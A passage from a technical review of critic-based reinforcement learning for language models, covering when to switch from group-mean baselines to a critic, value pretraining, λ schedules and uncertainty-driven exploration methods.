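EVPO had the best score on all four tasks in the paper. Pan and colleagues also tried thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best. Training with a higher threshold went well at first but collapsed later, and training with a lower one started slowly. On three tasks, the rule chose the critic more often as training went on. On Frozen Lake, this trend reversed around step 80, when learning stalled, so a critic that passes the test once can fail it later.

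Pan and colleagues prove that under this rule the variance of the advantages is R + min(P_A, P_B), which is never higher than with either baseline alone. The proof assumes that the rule uses the true EV, but they acknowledge that they have no bounds on the error of an estimate from a small sample.

That error can be large. Suppose an uninformative critic makes one prediction per answer, with random variation of about 0.1. In a group with one success in eight, it would still get a positive EV about 37% of the time, because the prediction for the successful answer only has to be somewhat above the group's average. If all eight rewards are equal, which is the most common case in a sparse run, the formula divides by zero, and the published algorithm does not specify what to do.

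Choosing the baseline using rewards from the same group can also bias the average update, because those rewards depend on the tokens that the baseline helps to judge. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) avoids this bias by using only earlier batches to set the balance between the critic and the group mean.

EV also ignores constant errors. If a critic tracks the true chances perfectly but always predicts 50 percentage points too high, its EV in the example above is still 0.17. But the average squared advantage determines how noisy the update is, and it is 0.45 for this critic, compared with 0.24 for the mean.

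Finally, the guarantee concerns noise and not discovery. A better baseline cannot make up for successes that the policy never finds.

### When a good score is misleading

A critic can score almost perfectly if developers compare it with the wrong target. Much PPO code trains the critic on a target that mixes the final reward with the critic's own later predictions. Qi and colleagues used such a target with λ = 0.99, and EV measured against it quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable.

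For a token 1,000 places before the end of an answer, the actual reward makes up only 0.004% of this target, and the critic's own predictions make up the rest. A critic that predicted 0.8 throughout one long answer and 0.3 throughout another would therefore closely match its targets nearly everywhere, even if only the second answer was correct. Qi and colleagues solved the problem by training and scoring the critic against the observed reward, which corresponds to setting λ = 1 in the critic's target.

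A critic can also get a good score just by predicting how hard each prompt is. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 10% and the other half 70%. A critic that predicts the prompt's pass rate, 0.1 or 0.7, throughout each answer has an EV of 0.375 across the whole batch but zero within each group, and the group mean already provides nearly the same information. Pan and colleagues' graph of EV on Sokoban pools 128 rollouts, while their switching rule uses one group at a time, so the two numbers measure different things.

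This may explain why a positive EV has not always been enough. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a new critic and one answer per prompt. On mathematics, EV rose from about −3 at step 10 to zero by step 30, but the run fell behind GRPO after about step 50, when EV was already positive. The critic was better than a single average for the whole batch, but not better than GRPO's separate mean for each prompt.

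On tasks where the model could run Python code, EV started at about −5, crossed zero around step 36 and reached 0.4 by step 200. The critic-based run caught up with GRPO and later overtook it. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic helps more on these tasks because it can separate a good plan from a later mistake in using a tool.

Their own method begins with group comparisons and switches to the critic only once the critic passes a stricter test. They use groups with both successes and failures and subtract the group mean from each reward, so the critic gets no credit for knowing a prompt's difficulty. The average EV must then exceed 0.2, and on average the critic must rank the correct answer higher in more than 65% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Both conditions must hold for ten steps in a row.

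After 100 steps, this method solved 17 percentage points more of the mathematics problems than the version that relied on a new critic from the start. However, the test of the critic uses only its prediction at the last token, when the answer is complete, so a critic could pass and still be poor at judging partial answers.

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) addressed the same problem by leaving prompts that the policy always or never solved out of the critic's training data, because these would encourage the critic to learn only how difficult a prompt is. The first two reinforcement learning runs used group means. The third introduced a critic, after 501 updates in which only the critic learned.

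Better predictions may also not improve the policy. In tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, the *T1* researchers doubled the critic's learning rate, which raised EV from −39 to +0.11, but the reward stayed flat. They concluded that they should look at the training data instead. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that each run measures EV on its own policy's rollouts, so a higher EV in one run than in another may reflect more predictable rewards rather than a more accurate critic.

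### Blending the two baselines

A switch has to discard one of the baselines, even when both contain useful information. Pan and colleagues derive an ideal mixture but do not use it, because it depends on the true chances of success, which nobody can observe. Venkatraman and colleagues get around this by choosing the mixture that best predicts the actual rewards. Sampling noise adds the same error to every mixture, so on average it does not change which one is best. Their method, TETHER, uses

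baseline = (1 − ρ) × leave-one-out group mean + ρ × critic's prediction

The weight ρ starts at 0. After each batch, the software finds the value that would have worked best, moves ρ 5% of the way towards it and uses the new ρ for the next batch.

A critic that would fail the EV test can still improve a blend. In the earlier example, a critic error of 0.09 gave an EV of −0.21. If those errors are unrelated to the true chances, the best weight on the critic is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), or 31%. The error variance of the baseline then falls to 0.028, down from 0.04 for the average alone. A critic that produces pure noise would get a weight of zero.

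With 4-billion-parameter models, TETHER did better than the critic alone on all four tasks. On Sudoku it still did worse than the group mean, although it gave the critic more weight there than on any other task. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that relying on a poor critic early in training slows the policy in ways that persist after the critic improves. If so, introducing the critic too early is worse than introducing it too late. They think a hard switch is better when batches are too small to estimate ρ or the critic changes too fast for a smoothed weight to keep up.

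### A procedure for deciding

The following procedure combines the safer parts of these methods. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Start with the group mean.** Train the critic on the same rollouts in the background. This takes memory and computing time but no extra rollouts.

2. **Score new predictions against the final reward.** Record each prediction before the critic trains on that answer, and never use a target that contains the critic's own predictions. A separate set of test prompts also guards against memorisation. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports EV on held-out rollouts every 50 steps.

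3. **Compare the critic with the baseline it would replace.** Calculate the average squared error of the critic and of the leave-one-out group mean on the same answers. Unlike EV, this comparison counts constant errors and gives no special credit for knowing a prompt's difficulty. The ordinary group mean would have an unfair advantage, because it includes the answer's own reward, which makes its squared error 23% smaller in a group of eight. Include every group that would enter the update, and report early and late parts of the answers separately.

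4. **Pool enough successes.** A batch of 1,024 rollouts with ten successes says little about a critic, but 20 such batches contain about 200. Add up the squared errors over all batches and machines before comparing them. The *T1* researchers warn that averaging separate EV values from different machines gives a biased result.

5. **Switch after a sustained lead.** Ten measurements in a row, as in Bai and colleagues' test, is a reasonable starting point. Keep λ at 1 for the policy at first, so that the critic's remaining errors add noise but no bias. If the critic is better only in the later parts of answers, use it only there or blend the two baselines.

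6. **Keep measuring, and go back if the lead disappears.** This is possible only while the run still samples groups, so it means giving up the saving from one answer per prompt. Bai and colleagues' method makes a permanent switch to single answers after at most 150 steps, even if the critic has not passed. In a sparse run, it is safer to stay with the group mean until it does.

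## Preparing and training a critic for long responses

A critic that fails these tests may only need better preparation. In 2025 and 2026, several groups published recipes for training critics on responses of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. The recipes share most steps, but the evidence for some steps is much stronger than for others.

### How an unprepared critic shortens answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) With ordinary PPO, the model's responses soon became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of AIME problems.

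They traced the failure to the common practice of initializing the critic from a reward model. The reward model had learned to score finished responses and gave lower scores to unfinished ones, so the critic's predictions rose as a response grew, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Because GAE gives credit for such rises, early tokens received positive advantages even in wrong answers.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias towards early tokens made the model prefer short responses. Their explanation seems incomplete, because an offset that depends only on a token's position cancels out on average, like any other baseline. The preference probably arises because the model chooses when to stop. Suppose a wrong answer gets a reward of −1, as in their experiments, and the critic predicts −3 near the start of a response, rising by 0.001 with each token. With λ at 0.95, a token that continues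 the response gets an advantage of about +0.02. A token that ends it there gets −1 − (−3) = +2, even though the answer is wrong.

### Pretrain the critic on varied rollouts

Their remedy, value pretraining, trains the critic before the policy starts to learn:

1. Freeze the policy and sample responses from it.
2. Train the critic to predict the final reward from every prefix of those responses.
3. Continue until the critic's error and its explained variance level off.
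4. Save the critic and use it for every run that starts from the same policy.

With a pretrained critic, the responses no longer collapsed in length. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of the recipe with and without this step. The full version scored 60% on AIME 2024. Removing value pretraining lowered the score to 11%, the largest drop from removing any of the recipe's seven components.

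The best length of pretraining for the critic is less clear. Yuan and colleagues compared 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining, each followed by 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The model then solved 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% of AIME problems, respectively. They suspect that the critic overfitted in the longest run. But the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was almost the same after 100 and 150 steps (63.3% and 63.6%), so the drop may be chance.

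When pretraining a critic, the choice of rollouts may matter as much as the number of steps. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2026) compared a 35-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Among responses longer than 24,000 tokens, 5.0% were correct under the initial policy, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 updates. A critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses could therefore learn to predict that long responses will fail, just when the policy needs to discover long ones that succeed.

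To prevent this, Shen and colleagues prepared the critic with pooled rollouts from weaker and stronger policies. The critic then predicted rewards better early in the run, and the policy learned faster. After 1,600 updates, the policy averaged 80.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 79.9% when the critic was prepared with only the initial policy's rollouts. This difference could be due to the amount of data rather than its variety, because the pooled set had five times as many rollouts (327,680 against 65,536) and almost ten times as many tokens.

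A larger pretraining set may help by itself. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a much larger set as essential to their method, SAO, but they do not publish a comparison of different sizes.

Pooling has two drawbacks for a run that starts with few successes. First, the stronger policies came from earlier experiments, which a team attempting a hard task for the first time doesn't have. Second, the team could begin with the rollouts from its pilot, but at a pass rate of 1%, a pilot of 12,800 rollouts contains only about 128 successes, fewer than easier prompts would supply.

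The other drawback is that pooled rollouts can make the critic too optimistic. A critic should predict how well the current policy will do, but a stronger policy in the pool may complete a promising opening correctly 60% of the time when the current one does so only 5% of the time. The critic therefore has to keep learning from fresh rollouts once the run begins.

### Control the new output layer

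A language model's last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the model into a critic, developers usually replace this layer with a new one, the value head, which produces a single number. In Shen and colleagues' model, the value head had only 2,048 weights but accounted for more than 99% of the squared size of the gradient in the first ten updates.

The imbalance follows from the head's formula, v = w · h, where v is the critic's prediction, w is the head's weights, and h is the output vector of the layers below. If the prediction is wrong by e, the gradient for the head is e × h. The gradient passed down to the rest of the network is e × w, which is far smaller because the entries of w start close to zero.

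Training code usually clips gradients, shrinking the whole gradient if its total size exceeds a limit, often 1. Shen and colleagues measured a total size of roughly 14 early in pretraining. With a limit of 1, clipping would shrink every part of that gradient by a factor of 14, including the small part that trains the rest of the network.

Shen and colleagues drew the head's starting weights from a narrower distribution, with a standard deviation of 1/(H + 1), where H is the number of weights. For their model, the standard deviation is about 0.0005. They also raised the critic's clipping limit from 1 to 10.

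The evidence for the narrower distribution of starting weights is better. It gave an average loss of 0.45 over the first 20 updates, compared with 0.72 for a standard deviation of 0.01. Rewards were −1 or +1 and the loss was half the squared error, so always predicting 0 would have given a loss of 0.50. The critic with larger starting weights was therefore worse at first than always predicting 0. By the end of pretraining, the loss was 0.24 with the wider distribution and 0.21 with the narrower one. Starting all the weights at zero worked almost as well.

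Raising the clipping limit reduced the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was 0.20 with either limit and with no limit. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the updates anyway, which may be why clipping made little difference.

Qi and colleagues instead changed the range of the output. An ordinary value head can predict 3 or −2 even when every reward is 0 or 1. Their recipe, BPCO (best practice critic optimization), passes the head's output z through a function that keeps the prediction between the lowest and highest possible reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, it is

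V = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π

In a test on 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, the unbounded critic made extreme predictions and training became unstable. With the bound, the reward approached 1. On about 40,000 problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered the score on AIME 2025.

A bounded critic needs care when successes are rare, because an untrained head produces a z near 0, which means a prediction of 0.5. In the earlier batch with ten successes and 1,014 failures, at λ = 1, each success would get an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5, so the failures would outweigh the successes about 100 to 1. A critic that predicts 0.01 would give the two groups about equal total weight.

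The bounded head has to reach a z of about −32 to predict 0.01. The function is around a thousand times flatter there than at 0, so the last part of the adjustment may be slow. An unbounded head with tiny starting weights initially predicts values near 0, which is almost right for such a run if failures earn 0, but not if they earn −1. Value pretraining should remove most of this initial error with either head. Developers can check whether it has by comparing the critic's average prediction with the pilot's pass rate.

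### Train the critic on the final reward

The critic's training target should be the reward the response actually earned. Qi and colleagues got misleadingly good scores from a target that mixed in the critic's own predictions.

Yuan and colleagues proposed decoupled GAE, which uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic uses λ = 1, so its target at every token is the final reward. The policy can use a lower λ to reduce noise. They argue that noisy targets harm the critic less because it fits an average, whereas noise in the advantages directly disturbs the policy.

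In the *VAPO* experiments, removing the separation reduced the score from 60% to 33%. Yuan and colleagues report a drop from 41.9% to 29.4%, but it probably has a different cause. Their version without separate λ values scored almost exactly the same as a run in which both networks used λ = 1. If they are the same run, the critic had the right target in both versions, and the drop came from using λ = 1 for the policy.

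### Set the policy's λ by response length

A fixed λ also causes problems for the policy. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the final reward has a weight of roughly λ^10,000 in the first token's advantage. At λ = 0.99 this is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so that advantage depends almost entirely on the critic.

Yue and colleagues adjust λ to the length of each response. The weights that GAE gives to successive prediction differences, 1 + λ + λ² + …, add up to about 1/(1 − λ). They set this sum to a fixed multiple α of the response length T, which gives

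λ = 1 − 1/(αT)

The weight of the final reward at the first token is then about e^(−1/α), regardless of response length. With α = 1.5 and 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.99993 and the weight is about 0.51. The other 0.49 goes to the critic's predictions at later tokens.

The published recipes use very different values of α. The table applies them to a response of 10,000 tokens.

| Setting | λ | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
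|---|---|---|
| Fixed, PPO's usual value | 0.95 | about 10⁻²²³ |
| Fixed, higher value | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| VAPO, α = 0.05 | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| BPCO, α = 0.4 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| SAO and S3AC, α = 1.5 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |
| No reliance on later predictions | 1 | 1 |

VAPO scored 60% with its length-based λ and 45% without it. This λ extended the horizon of each token's advantage from about 20 tokens to about 500. With VAPO's α of 0.05, though, the reward still has practically no direct influence on the opening of a long response. The critic has to carry information about success back to the beginning, so this setting needs a good critic.

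The best λ for the policy was usually just below 1. With a pretrained critic, Yuan and colleagues' model solved 34.3% of AIME problems at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. In Qi and colleagues' small test, the model fitted the training problems fastest with λ = 0.99, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 later fell. With λ = 1, the model avoided this fall but learned more slowly. Setting α = 0.4 was the best compromise.

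Despite these results, λ = 1 is still a reasonable starting point for an untested critic, because at that setting the critic's errors add noise but no bias. A run can move to α = 1.5 once the critic predicts rewards reliably. However, Bai and colleagues warn that basing λ on length can cause bias even with a perfect critic, because the length depends on tokens that the policy has not yet written when it chooses the current one.

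### Let the critic keep up with the policy

Each policy update changes the chances of success that the critic is trained to predict. Hou and colleagues therefore update the critic twice for every policy update and give it a learning rate five times as high. Shen and colleagues do the same, with two passes over each batch for the critic and one for the policy.

Hou and colleagues tested these choices with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved mathematics problems using Python. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. They found that the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mainly because of the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. They froze these layers in the critic and trained the experts. The table shows accuracy with and without each change.

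| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |

A second critic update helped on both benchmarks. It also clearly raised explained variance, but only after about 400 steps, so it may do little in the earliest phase of training. Freezing attention made a large difference on AIME 2025 but almost none on BeyondAIME, which is harder. Because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, the main evidence for freezing is that gradients were smaller and steadier.

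SAO is asynchronous. It trains on each rollout as soon as it is complete while the model continues to generate others, so some tokens come from an older version of the policy. SAO drops a token from the policy update if its probability has fallen by more than 30% or risen to more than six times its original value. When Hou and colleagues ran VAPO in the same setting without this filter, training collapsed after about 90 steps, so good critic training does not protect a run from outdated rollouts.

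### Skip tool outputs

An agent's rollout alternates between text the model writes and text a tool returns, such as the output of a program. Ordinary GAE would step through both token by token, even though the model did not choose the tool's tokens. A long tool output also weakens the link between earlier actions and the final reward. At λ = 0.99, an output of 5,000 tokens would multiply the reward's weight in the tool call's advantage estimate by about 10⁻²².

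SAO calculates advantages as if the model's own tokens followed one another directly. At the end of a tool call, the prediction difference is

δ = r + γ · V(first token of the next action) − V(last token of this action)

Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at the end of a tool call, and the tool returns an error that lowers the next prediction to 0.3. The last token of the call gets a δ of −0.2, which also lowers the advantages of earlier tokens through λ. The tool's output therefore still affects the advantage, including any part of the output that was bad luck. The method removes only the changes in prediction within the output, although Hou and colleagues describe it as filtering out the randomness of the environment.

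The paper does not compare this method with ordinary GAE, but it does test giving every token in an action the same advantage, based on one prediction per action. After 400 steps, the best version of that approach scored 87.3% on AIME 2025 and 62.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 89.8% and 66.8% for separate predictions at each token.

SAO's largest known use is in GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 750 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for any token. Earlier GLM models learned with GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the new model's tasks ran so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which it could not easily average, so it switched to PPO with a critic. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also lists SAO among the main techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. The model's training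 shows that critic training can work at a very large scale, but not how much the critic contributed to the result.

### Consider further changes with few successes in mind

Much PPO code normalises advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Qi and colleagues recommend against this. Near the end of training, when almost every answer is correct and the critic predicts this, the advantages should shrink towards zero. Normalisation scales them back up, so small errors in the critic's predictions become large updates. In the small test, removing normalisation left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. On the larger dataset, removing it made only a modest difference.

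The same arithmetic applies at the start of a sparse run. In a batch of 1,024 rollouts with a constant critic, normalisation gives each success an advantage of about +7 if there are 20 successes and +23 if there are two. A batch with two lucky answers therefore moves the policy about as strongly as one with 20 successes. Without normalisation, the batch with fewer successes would have smaller advantages overall and move the policy less, though Adam's rescaling would undo part of that difference.

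VAPO's second objective, which has a weight of 0.1 and trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, carries a similar risk. Yue and colleagues intended it to make better use of rare successes, and removing it lowered the score from 60% to 54%. But the objective averages over the tokens of correct answers only, so if a batch contains one correct answer, that answer determines the whole imitation term. A cautious developer would add this objective only once each batch contains a reasonable number of successes.

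Qi and colleagues also suggest giving the critic information that the policy does not get, such as the reference answer to a problem. The critic is used only during training, so this does not change how the finished model works. The ideal prediction also stays the same, because each problem has only one reference answer, but it can become easier to learn. A critic built from a model that solves 1% of the problems may be unable to tell which partial answers are likely to end correctly, and knowing the correct result should help.

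On the set of 40,000 problems, showing the critic the reference answer sped up training, raised explained variance and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. Full solutions, available for only 7,300 of the problems, helped a little. In the test with 1,460 problems, the policy also improved faster at first, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then declined, which Qi and colleagues interpret as overfitting. On open-ended tasks graded with rubrics, showing the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

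The method is therefore most promising with a large and varied set of prompts. Developers should track accuracy on problems not used in training, because neither the training reward nor the critic's explained variance would reveal overfitting.

### How much warm-up a run needs

Recipes differ in how long they train the critic before the policy starts to learn. Yuan and colleagues got their best result with 100 steps, and VAPO uses 50. SAO uses only ten steps of warm-up, but its critic has already had large-scale pretraining. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from warm-up in their small test, yet used 15 rounds in their larger mathematics runs.

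Much of the disagreement probably arises because a poor critic can do more damage in one setup than in the other. Yuan and colleagues started from a strongly biased reward model and used λ = 0.95, so the critic's errors went almost directly into the policy. Qi and colleagues bounded the predictions, trained on final rewards and limited how far each token's probability could move. Their small test also used problems the model could already solve, so the critic's training data included successes from the first batch.

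A run with few successes is closer to Yuan and colleagues' situation, because the critic has few successful examples to learn from in each batch. The critic's predictions on new rollouts are a better guide to when it is ready than a fixed number of steps.

### A cheaper start from group comparisons

Large-scale pretraining is expensive, and SAO's pretrained critic is not public. Bai and colleagues developed Li²SAO, described earlier, to avoid the need for a pretrained critic. It starts with group comparisons and switches to its own critic once that critic passes a test.

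In the first phase, the policy samples eight answers per prompt and uses GRPO's advantages. The critic trains on the same rollouts but does not learn to predict the reward itself. Its target is the reward minus the group mean, so it has to learn which answers are better than others to the same prompt. Three further rules shape its training:

- It learns only from groups with both successes and failures.
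- It ignores the opening that an answer shares with answers that had the opposite outcome, because that text cannot explain the difference.
- At the end of each answer, it incurs a penalty unless it rates a correct answer at least 0.1 higher than a wrong one from the same group.

In tests with models of 4 billion parameters, the switch came after 142 steps on mathematics and 137 on tasks with Python. Li²SAO's average score over three years of AIME problems was higher than that of both GRPO and the version of SAO without pretraining at every checkpoint. It also took slightly less time than that version of SAO, because it used groups mainly while responses were still short.

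The evidence for the special critic target is harder to interpret. When Bai and colleagues trained the critic on ordinary rewards instead, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 29.4% after 100 steps, compared with 39.0% for the full method. After 500 steps the gap was 3.3 points. The critic should hardly affect the policy before the switch, so either the altered run switched much earlier or much of the 100-step difference is due to chance.

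Training the critic to predict "reward minus group mean" also has a drawback at the switch to the second phase. Before an answer begins, the correct prediction is zero for every prompt, easy or hard, so the critic enters the second phase without having learned how difficult each prompt is. It has to learn this while the policy depends on its predictions. This caused no visible setback in the experiments, where training accuracy on mathematics kept pace with GRPO's after the switch. Training the critic on ordinary rewards during the first phase would avoid the problem, but the critic might then learn mostly about difficulty.

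Li²SAO is a sensible choice for a team without a pretrained critic, but its schedule relies on successes being fairly common. Each step uses 16 groups of eight responses. At a pass rate of 1%, only about 1.2 groups per step would be informative, so the critic would have trained on about 185 informative groups when the 150-step limit forced the switch. In a sparse run, the limit should depend on how many informative groups the critic has trained on.

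## Directing exploration by uncertainty and novelty

Even a well-trained critic only scores the answers that the policy happened to sample, so the policy still finds new approaches by chance.

A critic can also influence what the policy tries. Developers can reward the policy for reaching prefixes where the critic's predictions are unreliable. They can also use the predictions to decide which tokens to train on or which prompts to attempt. Unlike a baseline, an exploration bonus changes what the policy is rewarded for, so a badly designed one can teach the policy to produce unusual outputs instead of correct ones.

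### A bonus for disagreement between value heads

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, measure uncertainty by giving one critic several value heads. (CDE stands for curiosity-driven exploration.) The heads share the same underlying language model, but each trains on its own random subset of the prefixes in a batch. They should agree where there is plenty of training data and differ where there is little. The average of their predictions serves as the ordinary PPO baseline, and their disagreement adds a bonus to the advantage:

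new Aₜ = Aₜ + ω · min( |Aₜ|/κ, α · Bₜ )

Bₜ is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions just after token t. The weight ω and the scale α control the size of the bonus, and κ caps it. Dai and colleagues set α to 0.5 and κ to 3 for this bonus.

Suppose four heads predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 after a token with an advantage of −0.5. Their standard deviation is about 0.22, so with ω = 1 the bonus is 0.11 and the new advantage is −0.39. The cap allows a bonus of up to 0.17 here. With these settings, the bonus can reduce a penalty or increase a reward by at most a third, so it can never turn a penalty into a reward.

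The cap also makes the bonus very small when rewards are sparse. If the critic correctly predicts a 1% chance of success, a failure has an advantage of −0.01 at λ = 1, so the bonus cannot exceed about 0.003.

### The link to visit counts

Older exploration methods often pay a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in a given situation. Dai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the disagreement between many heads approaches a similar quantity as data accumulates:

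√((1 − ζ)/ζ) · σ · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

Here ζ is the share of the data that each head trains on, σ is the noise in the rewards, φ is a list of numbers describing the current situation, and Λ summarises the descriptions of all earlier situations. If the descriptions are all unrelated to each other, the last factor is about 1/√N. Otherwise it also depends on similar situations.

The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known, fixed features, but a language model's internal features change as the critic trains.

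The formula also doesn't explain some of the results. At ζ = 1, every head trains on the same data, so the predicted disagreement is zero. Yet Dai and colleagues used ζ = 1 for their runs with two and four heads, and four heads did about as well as 16 heads with ζ = 0.5. The disagreement in those runs must have come from something else, perhaps different starting weights.

Their measurements give better support for the link. Average disagreement fell steadily during training, and it was lower on the training problems than on AMC23 competition problems or GPQA, a set of science questions.

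### Results with one small model

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 46.5% |
| PPO with 2 heads | 46.6% |
| PPO with 4 heads | 48.5% |
| PPO with 8 heads | 48.1% |
| PPO with 16 heads | 48.6% |
| GRPO | 48.2% |
| GRPO with a perplexity bonus | 50.6% |

Using sixteen heads with the bonus improved PPO by 2.1 points, to about the level of GRPO without a bonus. Averaging several heads may improve the baseline even without the bonus, but no run tested the heads alone. The paper also doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs, and two of the four benchmarks are the small AIME sets.

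On AIME 2025, both PPO with 16 heads and GRPO with the perplexity bonus improved more slowly than the ordinary versions at first, then overtook them. A team that compared runs only in the earliest phase of training would therefore probably drop a bonus like this.

### The perplexity bonus and its cap

The perplexity bonus needs no critic. It rewards an answer for being improbable under the policy that wrote it:

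new reward = r + ω · min( |r|/κ, α · B ), with B = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(token t)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and B is the logarithm of its perplexity. Because the bonus is smaller for answers the policy wrote with confidence, surprising correct answers get a larger reward than other correct answers, and confident wrong answers get a larger penalty than other wrong ones. An ordinary entropy bonus cannot make this distinction, since the entropy at a given point does not depend on which token the policy samples.

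Dai and colleagues got the highest average accuracy, the 50.6% in the table, when they kept the bonus's weight high early in training and then cut it abruptly. Reducing the weight along a cosine curve gave 49.7%, and reducing it linearly gave 48.7%. Keeping it constant gave 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The bonus for disagreement had a constant weight, but disagreement shrinks during training.

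Whether the perplexity bonus helps when rewards are sparse depends on the score for a wrong answer. The bonus is capped at a fraction of the reward's size, so wrong answers that score 0 get no bonus. If a group has only one success, that success could earn up to 1.33 instead of 1, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. With this scoring, the bonus therefore has no effect in groups with one success or none.

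If failures score −1, as the proof in the paper assumes, each can earn a bonus of up to 0.33. With α and ω at 1, four wrong answers with B values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 get rewards of −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.67. If they form a group, GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1.46, −0.37, +0.73 and +1.10, so the update reinforces the two most surprising failures about as strongly as it would reinforce real successes. The cap keeps each reward negative, but GRPO's comparison within the group still gives the higher ones positive advantages, as it did with Wang's prediction bonus.

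### Treating disagreement as noise

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) also measures disagreement between critics but uses it to discourage exploration. Its method, AsyPPO, trains two critics that are much smaller than the policy. Critics that start from the same pretrained model and use the same data make almost identical predictions, so AsyPPO trains each one on a different half of the responses to every prompt. It uses the average of their predictions as the baseline. Two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each could reliably guide a policy with 14 billion, while only one such critic could not.

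AsyPPO uses the disagreement in two ways:

- It sets the advantage to zero at the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most. Liu and colleagues argue that these situations are already familiar and that further training on them leads to overfitting.
- It leaves the 20% of tokens where the critics disagree most out of the entropy bonus. The argument here is that outcomes at these points depend on chance or on incidental wording, so trying more alternatives there is wasteful. The tokens that the filter removed were mostly adverbs, interjections and similar words.

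In tests with a 4-billion-parameter policy and 0.6-billion-parameter critics, masking the advantages raised accuracy by about 6 points when each batch was used four times. The entropy filter prevented the collapse that an ordinary entropy bonus caused, and raised accuracy by about 7 points.

The best size for the filter is less certain. Removing 40% of tokens from the entropy bonus kept entropy steady with the 4-billion-parameter policy, but with an 8-billion-parameter policy, 20% worked best and larger filters led to entropy collapse. The published settings list a single random seed, and Liu and colleagues leave tests with more seeds to future work.

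### Opportunity or noise

Both readings of disagreement are plausible because disagreement has two causes. It is high when the policy has rarely reached a prefix, and also when answers that start with that prefix succeed or fail largely by luck. In the simplified setting of CDE's theorem, disagreement is roughly proportional to σ/√N, where N is the number of visits to the prefix and σ is how much outcomes vary by chance. The theorem treats σ as constant, so differences in disagreement reflect visits. AsyPPO's entropy filter makes sense if those differences mostly reflect luck.

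For rewards of 0 and 1, however, σ is 0.5 when the chance of success is 50% and only about 0.1 when it is 1%. The critics therefore disagree about as much on a prefix with a 50% chance of success after 2,500 visits as on one with a 1% chance after only 100. If no answer with a given prefix has ever succeeded, the critics all learn to predict zero, so they agree. When rewards are sparse, disagreement is thus a poor guide to where exploration is most needed.

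CDE and AsyPPO would handle a lone correct answer differently. If only one of 32 responses to a prompt is correct, only one of AsyPPO's two critics trains on it, so the critics will probably disagree about its text. CDE would reinforce the answer more because of this disagreement. AsyPPO would still reinforce it through its advantage but would stop encouraging the policy to vary the tokens where the critics disagree most. AsyPPO's approach may be more cautious, since the answer could be correct by luck.

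Two experiments would help decide between them, but neither paper includes either one. The first would freeze the policy and sample many continuations from each of a set of prefixes. This would measure the chance of success directly and show whether disagreement follows the number of visits or how random the outcome is. The second would start three runs from the same policy, giving high-disagreement tokens a bonus in one, applying AsyPPO's filter to them in another, and doing neither in the third. The most useful comparison would be how many previously unsolved problems each run solves.

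Both methods could also be right, because CDE's bonus favours tokens that lead to uncertain situations, while an entropy bonus makes the next choice more random once the policy reaches them.

### Choosing prompts with the critic's first prediction

A critic can direct exploration without changing any reward. Before the policy writes its first token, the critic can estimate the pass rate from the prompt alone. *S3AC* uses this estimate to select prompts of medium difficulty.

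Shen and colleagues score answers −1 or +1, so they first convert the prediction V into a probability, p_c = (V + 1)/2, and keep it between 0 and 1. They then combine it with the prompt's record of S successes in N attempts:

p̂ = (S + 3p_c)/(N + 3)

The critic's prediction thus counts as much as three attempts. The sampler accepts the prompt with probability

a = 0.3 + 0.7 · 4p̂(1 − p̂)

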